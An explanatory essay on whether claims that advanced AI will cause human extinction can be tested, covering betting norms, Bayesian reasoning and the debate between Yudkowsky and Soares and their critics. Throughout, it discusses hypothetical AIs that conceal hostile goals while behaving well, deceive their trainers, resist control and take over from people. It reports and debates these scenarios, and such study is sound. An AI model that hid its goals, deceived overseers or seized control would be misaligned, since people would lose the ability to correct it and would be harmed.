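# Skeptics, testable predictions and bets: the empirical challenge to AI doom claims

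## The predictive standard and the argument it is applied to

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill everyone on Earth, an outcome informally called "doom". The more careful term, AI catastrophe, covers both human extinction caused by AI and a permanent loss of human control of comparable gravity. A person's P(doom) is the probability they assign to such a catastrophe. The figure has a definite meaning only when it is stated with a time limit and conditions.

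The best-known holders of the belief are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky also founded the rationalist community, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong. Its members try to treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them on evidence. The community taught that people should be able to say what their beliefs lead them to expect to observe, and that a confident person should be willing to bet. Critics inside and outside the community have since used both teachings to challenge the claim about AI.

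### Anticipated experience and expected evidence

Yudkowsky set out the first teaching in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, an essay of 28 July 2007. In his metaphor, a belief is a tenant that pays rent by constraining what its holder expects to experience. His example is a man on a roof with a bowling ball and a clock, who believes that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres tall. Neither belief is an experience, but together they imply one. The ball should take √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about 4.9 seconds, to fall, so if he drops it when the second hand points at the 12, he should hear the crash as the hand reaches the 1. If he heard it at the 3 instead, he would know that something he believed was false.

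Yudkowsky uses the example of phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought caused fire. Believers in phlogiston could explain any fire once they had seen it, but the theory didn't help them predict anything in advance. Yudkowsky recommends asking what a belief rules out, because a belief that rules out nothing is no use for prediction.

Yudkowsky accepts that the world contains things nobody senses directly, such as atoms, and the rule permits claims about them if something observable follows. A claim about a machine's hidden goals can therefore meet the standard. When a reader objected that he had revived verificationism (roughly, the doctrine that a claim means no more than the observations that would confirm it), he replied that a belief with no observable consequences might well be true, but that no evidence could ever distinguish it from the countless false ones. The rule also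 sets no deadline, so a claim about an event decades away can formally satisfy it and still give nobody anything to check this year.

A companion essay of August 2007, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, adds a constraint from probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible observation. Then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H once E has turned up. Today's confidence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible confidences, each weighted by its chance of coming about.

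Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 40% chance that his roof leaks. If it leaks, a storm has an 80% chance of leaving a damp patch on the ceiling. If it is sound, there is still a 30% chance of a patch from condensation. The overall chance of a patch is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. Seeing one raises his confidence in the leak to 0.32 / 0.50 = 64%, and a dry ceiling lowers it to 0.08 / 0.50 = 16%. These outcomes are equally likely, and the average of 64% and 16% is his original 40%. If he had started out 90% sure of a leak, he would have expected a patch with probability 75%. Seeing one would have raised his confidence only to 96%, while a dry ceiling would have lowered it to 72%. An expected result therefore changes a confident person's view much less than an unexpected one does.

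An observation and its absence cannot both support the same theory. Yudkowsky illustrates the error with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which the court took both a prisoner's fear and her calm as proof of guilt. A theory can, however, legitimately predict opposite outcomes under different conditions. A commenter pointed out that global warming predicts higher temperatures in Europe unless the Gulf Stream shifts, in which case it predicts lower ones. Yudkowsky accepted such conditions if they are observable and the theorist states them in advance. Much of the quarrel over AI is about whether the pessimists stated observable conditions in advance.

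### Why bets became a test

Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) made the fullest early case for betting. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, complained that academics earn publications, grants and tenure mainly by telling a good story, because insiders hand out these rewards long before anyone knows who was right. He proposed "idea futures", a market in which scholars would bet money on how a scientific controversy will be resolved. In such a market, Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist whose contemporaries dismissed continental drift as impossible, could have offered a small bet at 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being proved right. His opponents would then have had to accept that figure or put up money to push it down.

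The idea has some experimental support. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) describes a project in which Camerer and colleagues tried to replicate 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Traders in a prediction market bet on the outcomes beforehand, and the market prices were very good at distinguishing the studies that replicated from those that did not. The traders were betting on results that an experiment would soon settle, and they could expect to be alive to collect any winnings.

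Hanson wrote about institutions, while his colleague Alex Tabarrok treated betting as a test of individual honesty in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). Tabarrok wrote the post after the *New York Times* public editor criticised the forecaster Nate Silver for offering a critic a bet on the presidential election. Silver's model then put the odds at between 3 and 4 to 1 in Barack Obama's favour. Tabarrok argued that a forecaster who believes his odds should take either side of a modest bet at those odds.

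The arithmetic supports Tabarrok's claim. At 3 to 1, the backer of Obama risks $3 to win $1. If Silver believes Obama has a 75% chance, his expected gain from backing him is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so he has no reason to prefer either side. If he publishes 75% but privately believes 60%, backing Obama gives him an expected loss of 60 cents, which is the tax. Tabarrok also suggested letting a coin choose Silver's side, to remove any suspicion that he wants a particular winner. But a coin toss makes his expected gain zero whatever he believes, so he pays the tax only when the critic picks the side.

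Bryan Caplan, a third George Mason economist, went furthest, writing on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had persuaded him that intellectuals who refuse to bet are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, published on Bet On It, he added that a long record of winning bets is a strong sign of reliable judgment.

This is too strong as a rule about refusals to bet. A reader of the Econlib post observed that betting depends on appetite for risk as well as on confidence. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* reproduces the economist Noah Smith's argument that a bet can be a hedge, since someone may wager on an outcome he thinks unlikely because it would hurt him elsewhere. Tabarrok replied on Marginal Revolution (2013) that most bets create an unusual asset that nobody can easily offset in other markets, and that the prospect of betting makes people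 think harder before they speak. His reply works well for bets about elections or unemployment, but less well for a bet about the end of the world, where the value of money depends on who wins.

A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias noted that people with improbable but valuable ideas have good reason to decline an even-money bet on them. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance should also decline an even-money bet that it will happen, and declining is not evidence that he is insincere. The betting norm on LessWrong is milder than Caplan's. A person offered a bet should either take it or revise his probability until the bet no longer looks profitable, since the other side may know something he doesn't.

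Calibration extends the test from one claim to many. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Even ten forecasts are weak evidence of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 80% will see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time. Someone who forecasts the region's average chance of rain every day will also be well calibrated, but can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet. Nobody can compile a track record on a one-off event such as extinction. The nearest substitute is a record on other questions, and how far skill carries over from those is open to dispute.

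### The argument for catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that the book was a *New York Times* bestseller and was endorsed by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The "it" in the book's title is artificial superintelligence, a system far better than any human at practically every mental task. The argument's premises are as follows.

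1. Human ability is not a ceiling. Nothing in physics prevents a machine from thinking better than people do.
2. AI companies are racing to build such a machine, and unless governments stop them one will succeed.
3. Engineers grow AI systems and do not craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows how to choose the goals that come out of it. A superintelligence made this way would very probably want something its makers did not intend.
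4. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take the resources that people live on and to stop them from interfering.
5. People would lose that contest, because their opponent would be better than they are at strategy, technology and everything else that decides it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents this as the book's one "easy call" about a technology whose course is otherwise hard to predict.

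The conclusion is conditional and has no date. MIRI says in *The Problem*, its statement of the case, that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. A P(doom) is therefore the product of at least two probabilities. Someone who gives a 95% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, and a 50% chance that anyone builds it by 2045, has a P(doom) by that year of about 48% from this route. If 2045 arrives without superintelligence, humanity's survival will have tested only the 50% estimate.

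Some of the premises are also easier to check now than others. Researchers can look for evidence on the claim that developers cannot choose a system's goals, because it concerns methods in use today. Premises 4 and 5 describe how a machine that does not yet exist would behave.

Many people who worry about AI accept only part of this. The reviewer in *Book Review*, a sympathetic response to the book, would insert a single word, so that everyone "probably" dies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, is much less confident than its authors. He doubts that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that matters, and he suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow a machine takeover. He still thinks that a reader who accepts a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious. Others give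 far lower probabilities, and moderate doubts are enough to produce them. Someone who gives each of the five premises 80%, assuming the ones before it, arrives at 33%; at 50% each the product is 3%. (These figures cover one route to catastrophe, and there may be others.)

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 3% and a critic who puts it at 0.1% both expect humanity to survive, so a decade without catastrophe would be consistent with both views. The demand for predictions most strongly challenges the claim that doom is nearly certain.

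### The critics and what they ask for

Some critics share the predictive standard and say that the people who teach it have not met it. Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008. Matthew Barnett, a long-time participant in the community's debates on forecasting, co-wrote an essay from the AI start-up Mechanize that calls the doom case unfalsifiable. Caplan, who is more of a friendly outsider but shares the taste for wagers, calls the fear of AI "fanciful" in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Their arguments have particular force against Yudkowsky because he cannot easily reject the standard they start from.

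Other critics start from falsifiability. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, asks what would falsify the doom claim, a question people commonly ask of a scientific hypothesis. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could contradict it. A theory either meets this criterion or doesn't, whereas the rationalist standard is a matter of degree. If someone gives an event a 90% probability and it doesn't happen, that counts against the estimate but doesn't strictly contradict it.

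Followers of Popper and of the physicist David Deutsch also object that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. If they are right, a good calibration score would not make any forecast about superintelligence credible, including the optimists' forecasts. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a simpler objection, that the book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments.

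Critics of both kinds often fail to distinguish three demands. They want the theory to make a testable prediction, and they want its advocates to answer for their past predictions and to bet. Whether the theory makes a testable prediction depends on what it implies, so a critic can check without knowing anything about its advocates. Holding advocates to their past predictions requires dated statements in their original wording. A bet mainly shows how sincere someone is and how precisely they have thought, which doesn't guarantee that they are right.

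A critic who says both that the doom case predicts nothing and that its predictions have failed must be speaking of different claims, because a theory is testable if a prediction that really follows from it has failed. The first charge may be about the five premises, and the second about some side forecast of the pace or design of AI. Making both charges is fine as long as the critic says which claims each one is about. An unwillingness to bet does not show that a theory is empty either. A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on extinction will not live to collect, although Yudkowsky and Caplan avoided this problem in their bet by having Caplan pay first.

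## The charge that doom theories cannot be tested

In 2024, Barnett argued that doom theories cannot be tested, in a comment on MIRI's new communications strategy, which was to tell the public bluntly that AI was likely to kill everyone. He welcomed the candour and was equally blunt in reply. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%.

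1. Anyone whose model of the world supports such confidence about how things end should also be able to make novel predictions, meaning forecasts about the years before the end that follow from the model and that rival views would not make.
2. MIRI's researchers rarely offer any.
3. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking the model before the catastrophe arrives.
4. The record of past technologies makes doom improbable to begin with, and a theoretical argument that nobody can check should not move people far from that starting point.

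Barnett concluded that MIRI had not justified its confidence, and that shutting down AI research on that basis would be premature. He did not conclude that doom is impossible, and a probability a little under 20% would still be a serious risk. The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which Yudkowsky rejects because he thinks an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher version of the charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, which builds tools for automating work, so they have a stake in the answer. They begin by noting that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. Their argument can be put this way:

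1. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones.
2. Such a prediction deserves belief only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it.
3. A theory cannot gain that evidence if it yields predictions about future superintelligent systems and nothing testable about the systems that come before them.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a theory like this, because they discount the friendly behaviour of current systems and have always found their views compatible with whatever happened.

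Barnett and his co-founders therefore call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science". They add that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence that a hostile superintelligence already exists. By "theological" they mean not based on observation, rather than false. Belief in a flat Earth is false, they say, but it starts from something people observed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about idealised, enormously powerful beings that nobody has seen.

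The essay's best-known illustration is a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He may be generous, or he may plan to poison everyone, and bringing cookies is consistent with both. Without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning story is implausible, and Barnett and colleagues say the same of the idea that AIs that act friendly are hiding hostile goals.

The comparison depends on a starting probability that it does not supply. Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies as often as generous people do. The cookies then leave the chance of poison at one in a million, which is low because poisoners are rare. Someone who starts with a 50% chance that training will give an AI hostile goals, and who thinks a hostile AI would behave as well for now as a friendly one, will likewise stay at 50% after seeing it behave well. The two sides disagree about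 whether hostile goals are as rare among AIs as poisoners are among coworkers.

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They do not say that good behaviour counts for nothing, and even noisy evidence accumulates. Suppose a friendly AI has a 99% chance of getting through a month without an alarming incident and a hostile one has a 90% chance. If we start with a 50% probability that an AI is hostile, a clean month lowers it to about 48%, and an alarming one raises it to 91%. Twelve clean months lower it to 24% if the months are independent. A pessimist can avoid this conclusion only by holding that a hostile AI would hide its goals perfectly. Evidence from behaviour cannot test that version of the theory, so the charge is correct about it.

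Elsewhere in the essay, however, the Mechanize founders argue that evidence already counts against the theory. They say that it would most naturally lead people to expect to catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens, and that a theory of human-like drives better fits the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite. Nothing can count against a theory that is compatible with everything, so "functionally" must refer to how its holders treat the evidence. One reader who agreed with this part of the essay suggested asking whether Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if none of the cited misbehaviour had occurred. He was fairly sure they would not have. If he is right, then by conservation of expected evidence, they cannot count the misbehaviour as support.

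Andreessen, writing from outside the rationalist community, asked in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) what would falsify the doom claim. The essayist Freddie deBoer wrote in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* that "that which is not definable cannot be falsifiable". He was discussing the "singularity", or runaway AI, the idea that a sufficiently capable system will improve itself and quickly develop godlike intelligence. He argued that nobody can ever declare a forecast of such an event wrong, because nobody has given clear criteria for recognising one.

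A forecaster could fix this vagueness by defining a runaway as, say, a year in which AI systems working without human researchers halve the time needed to develop their successors. The book's conclusion does not need such a definition, because it is clear enough what would count as everyone dying. Its argument requires only that somebody builds a superintelligence, whether or not through a sudden runaway. deBoer's objection therefore weakens forecasts of sudden self-improvement more than it weakens the claim about what happens once a superintelligence exists.

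### Whether one theory can be untestable alone

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, replied to Barnett's comment by asking whether Barnett would say the same about him. Barnett said he would not, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years and had tried to spell out his models. Kokotajlo replied that he considered his views similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. He put the chance of literal extinction below 50%, and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. Barnett had thus judged similar theories differently, which suggests that he was partly judging the people who held them.

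After the two men talked in person, Kokotajlo argued in writing that falsifiability is a symmetrical relation between two theories. In his view, calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y predict the same observations, which makes Y just as unfalsifiable.

The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this precise. For an observation E,

odds of X against Y after E = odds before E × P(E|X) / P(E|Y).

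Someone who puts the probability of doom at 20% gives it odds of 1 to 4, and someone at 80% gives it odds of 4 to 1. Moving the first person to the second's estimate would take evidence 16 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. If both theories give every observation of the next ten years the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and both people will end the decade with the same estimates they have now.

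On this account, it is a mistake to argue that doom is false because it is unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo said that someone who rejects doom as unfalsifiable should admit to preferring the non-doom theory on other grounds, such as a low prior probability or deference to experts, and should expect no future evidence to change his mind. Barnett had come fairly close to saying this, since he based his low probability of doom on the record of past technologies. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone whose only argument against doom is that it cannot be tested.

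Kokotajlo still saw two uses for talk about falsifiability. The first is to establish when theories agree and for how long, because finding a point on which they differ, and making it clear enough to bet on, is progress. The second is to notice who makes such points harder to find, which helps people decide whom to trust. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predictions that their listeners don't already accept, while the best forecasters look for disagreements and offer bets on them. Comparing people on this measure, Kokotajlo thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI. He also believed that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

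He also complained that critics had changed their objection. By his account, MIRI had said that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can) was coming and would kill everyone, and other people denied both claims. When progress forced them to concede the first, he said, they began to complain that the second was unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves credit for the first claim, which critics once dismissed. But this gives little support to the second, because many optimists, Barnett among them, also expect very capable AI.

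Kokotajlo said that doom theories and their rivals predict the same events until it is basically too late. This is a factual claim about how AI will develop, and Yudkowsky and Soares make it too. They divide history into a period when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a later period when it could. They say that alignment methods, which are ways of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, can be tested only in the earlier period and must work at the first attempt in the later one. Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between the two periods. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where engineers can see failures and correct them.

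If the Mechanize founders are right about the middle range, their charge that doom theories cannot be tested becomes harder to sustain. A theory that AIs will acquire hostile goals has implications for AIs that are strong enough to resist control sometimes but too weak to win, and people could observe those AIs and survive. The charge would still hold if pessimists refused to say in advance what they expected to see. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to refusing when they compare AIs to captive dragons that would turn on their keepers once fully grown, however quickly they grew.

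Another participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo objected that he had changed the meaning of "falsifiability", which Barnett had used in its ordinary sense. In that sense, a theory is falsifiable if some observation could contradict it, so one of two competing theories can be falsifiable when the other is not. The objector's first example was the claim that Jesus will come again and the claim that he will not. His return tomorrow would confirm the first claim and refute the second, while an uneventful day would refute neither, so over any finite period only the second is falsifiable. The other example had three theories, of which one implies that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and a third that it may or may not be. Looking at the sky could contradict either of the first two but not the third.

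Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects the Second Coming must give some chance to its happening tomorrow, so each uneventful day is slight evidence against the prophecy. Suppose a believer gives an 80% chance to a return within the next hundred years, spread evenly over them. His confidence should fall to 78% after ten uneventful years, 67% after fifty, 29% after ninety and zero after a hundred. Kokotajlo expected that in practice confidence in the prophecy would shrink but never quite reach zero, but he thought the same was true of respectable physical theories. Mainstream theories of cosmology allow a tiny chance that random fluctuations will produce a brain with any experiences at all, so no observation strictly contradicts them either.

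He argued that what the sky's colour shows about the permissive theory depends on the rival theory. If the rival also makes no prediction about colour, seeing the sky favours neither. If the rival implies a blue sky and the permissive theory gives blue only an even chance, then someone who starts out undecided between them and sees blue should lower the probability they assign to the permissive theory from 50% to 33%.

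The objector replied that cosmologists can state as a background assumption that they are not such brains, which makes their theories falsifiable in the ordinary sense. He also restated his point in a form that Kokotajlo could largely accept, saying that a hypothesis runs less risk of being refuted than its rivals if it permits everything they permit and adds no prediction of its own. His example was MIRI's first blog post, *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), from which he drew the predictions that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. He thought these predictions had aged very well, but an AI without charisma would not have refuted the claim that some AI could have it.

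Kokotajlo is right about the probability, but his treatment of the prophecy works only because the believer spread his expectation over definite years. A believer who sets no date can keep postponing the predicted event and lose almost no confidence. The conclusion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional and undated, so uneventful years cannot count against it until somebody builds a superintelligence.

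The comparison with prophecy also overlooks that the book's claim is falsifiable in the standard sense. If somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and humanity flourished alongside it for a century, that would contradict the book's conclusion. The claim that such a machine would be safe is harder to see refuted, because in the worst case nobody would be left to record the result. The difficulty is that the decisive test cannot happen until the machine is built, which is too late to inform the decision to build it.

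### Changing one's mind by evidence and by argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had worked on formalising the idea that AI systems would seek power, used probability theory to argue that MIRI's theory had been testable all along. In his experience, people sympathetic to MIRI denied this. He reasoned that people gain confidence in a theory by observing things that are more likely if it is true. MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident over the years, so they must have made such observations. Conservation of expected evidence then implies that events could have turned out differently and lowered their confidence.

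Suppose a pessimist raised his probability of doom from 50% to 80% because of a development he had thought 40% likely. If the development had not occurred, his estimate should have fallen to 30%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to the original one (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%). He could therefore have said beforehand what would make him less worried. If he says that nothing would have, the increase was unjustified. Turner applied the same reasoning to optimists, who cannot lower their estimates because language models have turned out well while also maintaining that the doom hypothesis implies nothing about language models.

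One reply, from someone who preferred experiments and worked on what he called a heavily empirical team, was that people also learn by thinking. A mathematician can learn that a theorem is true by proving it, without observing anything new about the world. Conservation of expected evidence assumes a person who already knows everything his hypotheses imply, and no human does. A researcher can therefore reasonably become more pessimistic after working out that a promising safety technique would fail against a cleverer system.

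This defeats Turner's inference as a general rule, since confidence can grow without an observation behind it. But it helps the pessimists less than it may seem to, because the mathematician's colleagues can check her proof line by line, whereas the argument for doom consists largely of judgments about likelihood on which competent people differ. Reasoning also doesn't justify shifting steadily in one direction, since someone who expects another month of thought to leave him more worried should be more worried already.

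A different participant, a pessimist, said he had changed his mind because other people kept giving invalid reasons for their beliefs about AI, he could see flaws in their hopes for alignment, and his own attempts had failed too. From this he predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment and that the field would keep reaching a consensus on reasoning too weak to justify one. Both predictions are observable, which supports Turner, but they are poor tests of doom because an optimist can accept both. Barnett and his co-founders, for example, expect engineers to make AI safe by releasing systems and fixing the faults, without a general theory of alignment.

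On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues had a related argument about what should count as evidence. One wrote that arguments about AI risk often have to be logical, because there are good reasons to think dangerous behaviour will be absent, or trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. On this view, if someone can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers that present models can't carry out, that is already a reason for concern about future ones. The reader is right that such reasoning can count, but it shows only that something could happen, and the people at MIRI whom Barnett was criticising claim that it very probably will.

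### Untestable in principle, untestable today and unsafe to test

Critics who call doom untestable may mean that no observation could ever bear on it, that nobody yet knows how to make the relevant observation, or that making it would be too dangerous. Vojtech Kovarik, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to distinguish these meanings by asking LessWrong readers for cases in which it would have been a mistake to infer that a claim was false because it seemed unfalsifiable. He wanted claims that are now indisputably true but would have seemed both false and untestable to people in other circumstances.

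His own best example was about people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They see that things fall down, but Newton's theory that every object attracts every other would strike them as strange and needlessly complicated, and no experiment they could realistically perform would seem to support it. A reader objected that they could carry out the Cavendish experiment, which measures the tiny attraction between heavy balls in a laboratory. The objection undermines the example, but it also shows that people who call a claim untestable may not have thought of the test.

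Cosmology supplied an example of a theory closer to being untestable in principle. In about 100 billion years, the distant galaxies will have faded from view, and the galaxies near ours will probably have merged into one. All the matter that astronomers could see then would be in a single lump. The true theory, that there are billions of other galaxies, would look false to them, and they could not test it.

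In the discussion, Kovarik agreed that he should have asked when a claim's untestability isn't evidence against it. He accepted suspicion of untestable claims as a defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking, but thought that many scientists go further and stop paying attention to such claims. One reader argued that the suspicion must often mislead, because if a claim is unfalsifiable then so is its denial, and both can't be false. This argument holds in Kokotajlo's symmetrical sense of "unfalsifiable" but fails in the standard sense, in which the prophecy of the Second Coming is unfalsifiable but its denial is falsifiable.

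Doom theories can be tested in principle, unlike claims about the vanished galaxies, because somebody could build the machine and find out. Parts of the theory cannot yet be tested, including the suggestion that a well-behaved AI is concealing its goals. One sympathetic reader of the Mechanize essay thought that a complete solution to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, might expose such concealment, though he thought this would be very hard to achieve.

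Testing directly whether AI will cause human extinction would be dangerous. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) observe that people should not try the experiment unless they are already confident that AI will not cause extinction. Even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. They therefore asked whether theorists could study the question in a formal model, and what such a model would have to include.

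For this purpose they formulated a hypothesis called the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under the extinction-level version, almost any goal people could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. The hypothesis is weak because it concerns only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, so someone may accept it and still doubt that any real system will come near that limit. The three authors take no position on whether it is true.

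They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointed straight at the Moon and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. They can judge his argument with an inaccurate model of spaceflight, as long as the model includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the time the journey takes. A model with a stationary Moon can't be used to test Bob's argument, however good it is otherwise.

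Kovarik and colleagues then apply the method to a representative argument for their hypothesis, deriving one condition from each step.

| Step in the argument | What an informative model must include | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not simple built-in labels | A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" |
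| A badly specified goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the AI can modify or dismantle almost anywhere | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose many parts are inert |
| Enough disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI would get round any restriction | At least one means of doing so: flexible agents or other powerful processes to work through, the ability to copy itself, restrictions located inside the world it acts on, or effects its designer did not foresee | A model of the Earth built inside the computer game Minecraft |

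Whatever the argument, the designers must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of war between medieval kingdoms. A rigorous theoretical result also requires a solvable model, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find the AI's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Simple toy problems and some variants of poker are solvable in this sense, but the real world is not, although it meets all the other conditions.

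Each feature in the table makes a model harder to solve. A model with all of them may be too complicated to prove anything about, and simplifying it enough for proofs will tend to remove something the argument depends on. Experiments on real AI systems may require ever more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues tentatively conclude that extinction caused by AI "might be a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods".

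They have not proved this. They derived the conditions from one argument, although they expect similar arguments to yield similar conditions, and they inferred the complexity of a suitable model without trying to build one. They also acknowledge that researchers might break the question into smaller problems and study each in a manageable model. A model that cannot be solved on paper could still be used for experiments.

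In a post introducing *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik wrote that researchers in AI and computer science would have been unlikely to find evidence of the risk with their usual methods, even if the law held in the real world. If so, the fact that those fields had not established the danger is weak evidence against it. It doesn't justify great confidence in doom either, because the evidence would look the same if there were no danger.

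The Mechanize argument opens with a claim about what current training methods do to an AI's preferences. Researchers could study this smaller claim separately, because it concerns how engineers make AIs now and there are already systems to examine. Someone who defends the book by saying that the final catastrophe cannot safely be tested still needs to explain what those systems should be like if the claim is true.

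## Predicting an outcome without predicting the path to it

Yudkowsky rejects Barnett's demand for forecasts about the years before the predicted catastrophe. When an interviewer asked how he could establish a track record before everybody died, he said the endpoint was easier to predict than the path. Barnett called this a cop-out, because forecasts usually become less reliable the further ahead they look.

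Yudkowsky had worked out the idea in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster. A weak player guessing either man's next move can only pick the best move he can see himself, so he will make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it leads him to expect the game to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a defeat would count against it.

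His other example was a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive. To justify that expectation, he must know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the roads. Yudkowsky and Soares now use the chess program Stockfish to make the argument. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that the AI will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward.

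A reader of the 2008 essay objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another reader replied that someone who knows the chances of each bounce can work out where the ball will finish, but that predicting Kasparov's victory requires knowing that he is trying to win. An endpoint may be predictable because almost every path leads there, or because something is choosing its path to get there.

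Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where they point out that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose and that an ice cube in hot water will melt, however unpredictable the details. Their argument for doom applies similar reasoning to an AI's goals. If very few of the goals that training could produce are good for people, then not knowing which one will emerge is a reason to expect a bad one. But in a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, we know that all but one of the 13,983,816 combinations lose. Nobody has a comparable count of goals, and training is not a random draw, since companies select for behaviour that people like.

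### Why there may be no agreed warning

Yudkowsky made a related argument about timing in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors feigning apathy responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look frightened in front of others. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

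He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have no such alarm, because people would be able to dispute every sign of its approach until it was running. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. One reader compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, where the player always expects to need another twenty rolls, even just before the last one.

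For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know what superintelligence would do but not when it will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes the date as a "hard call". Similarly, when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready in six years.

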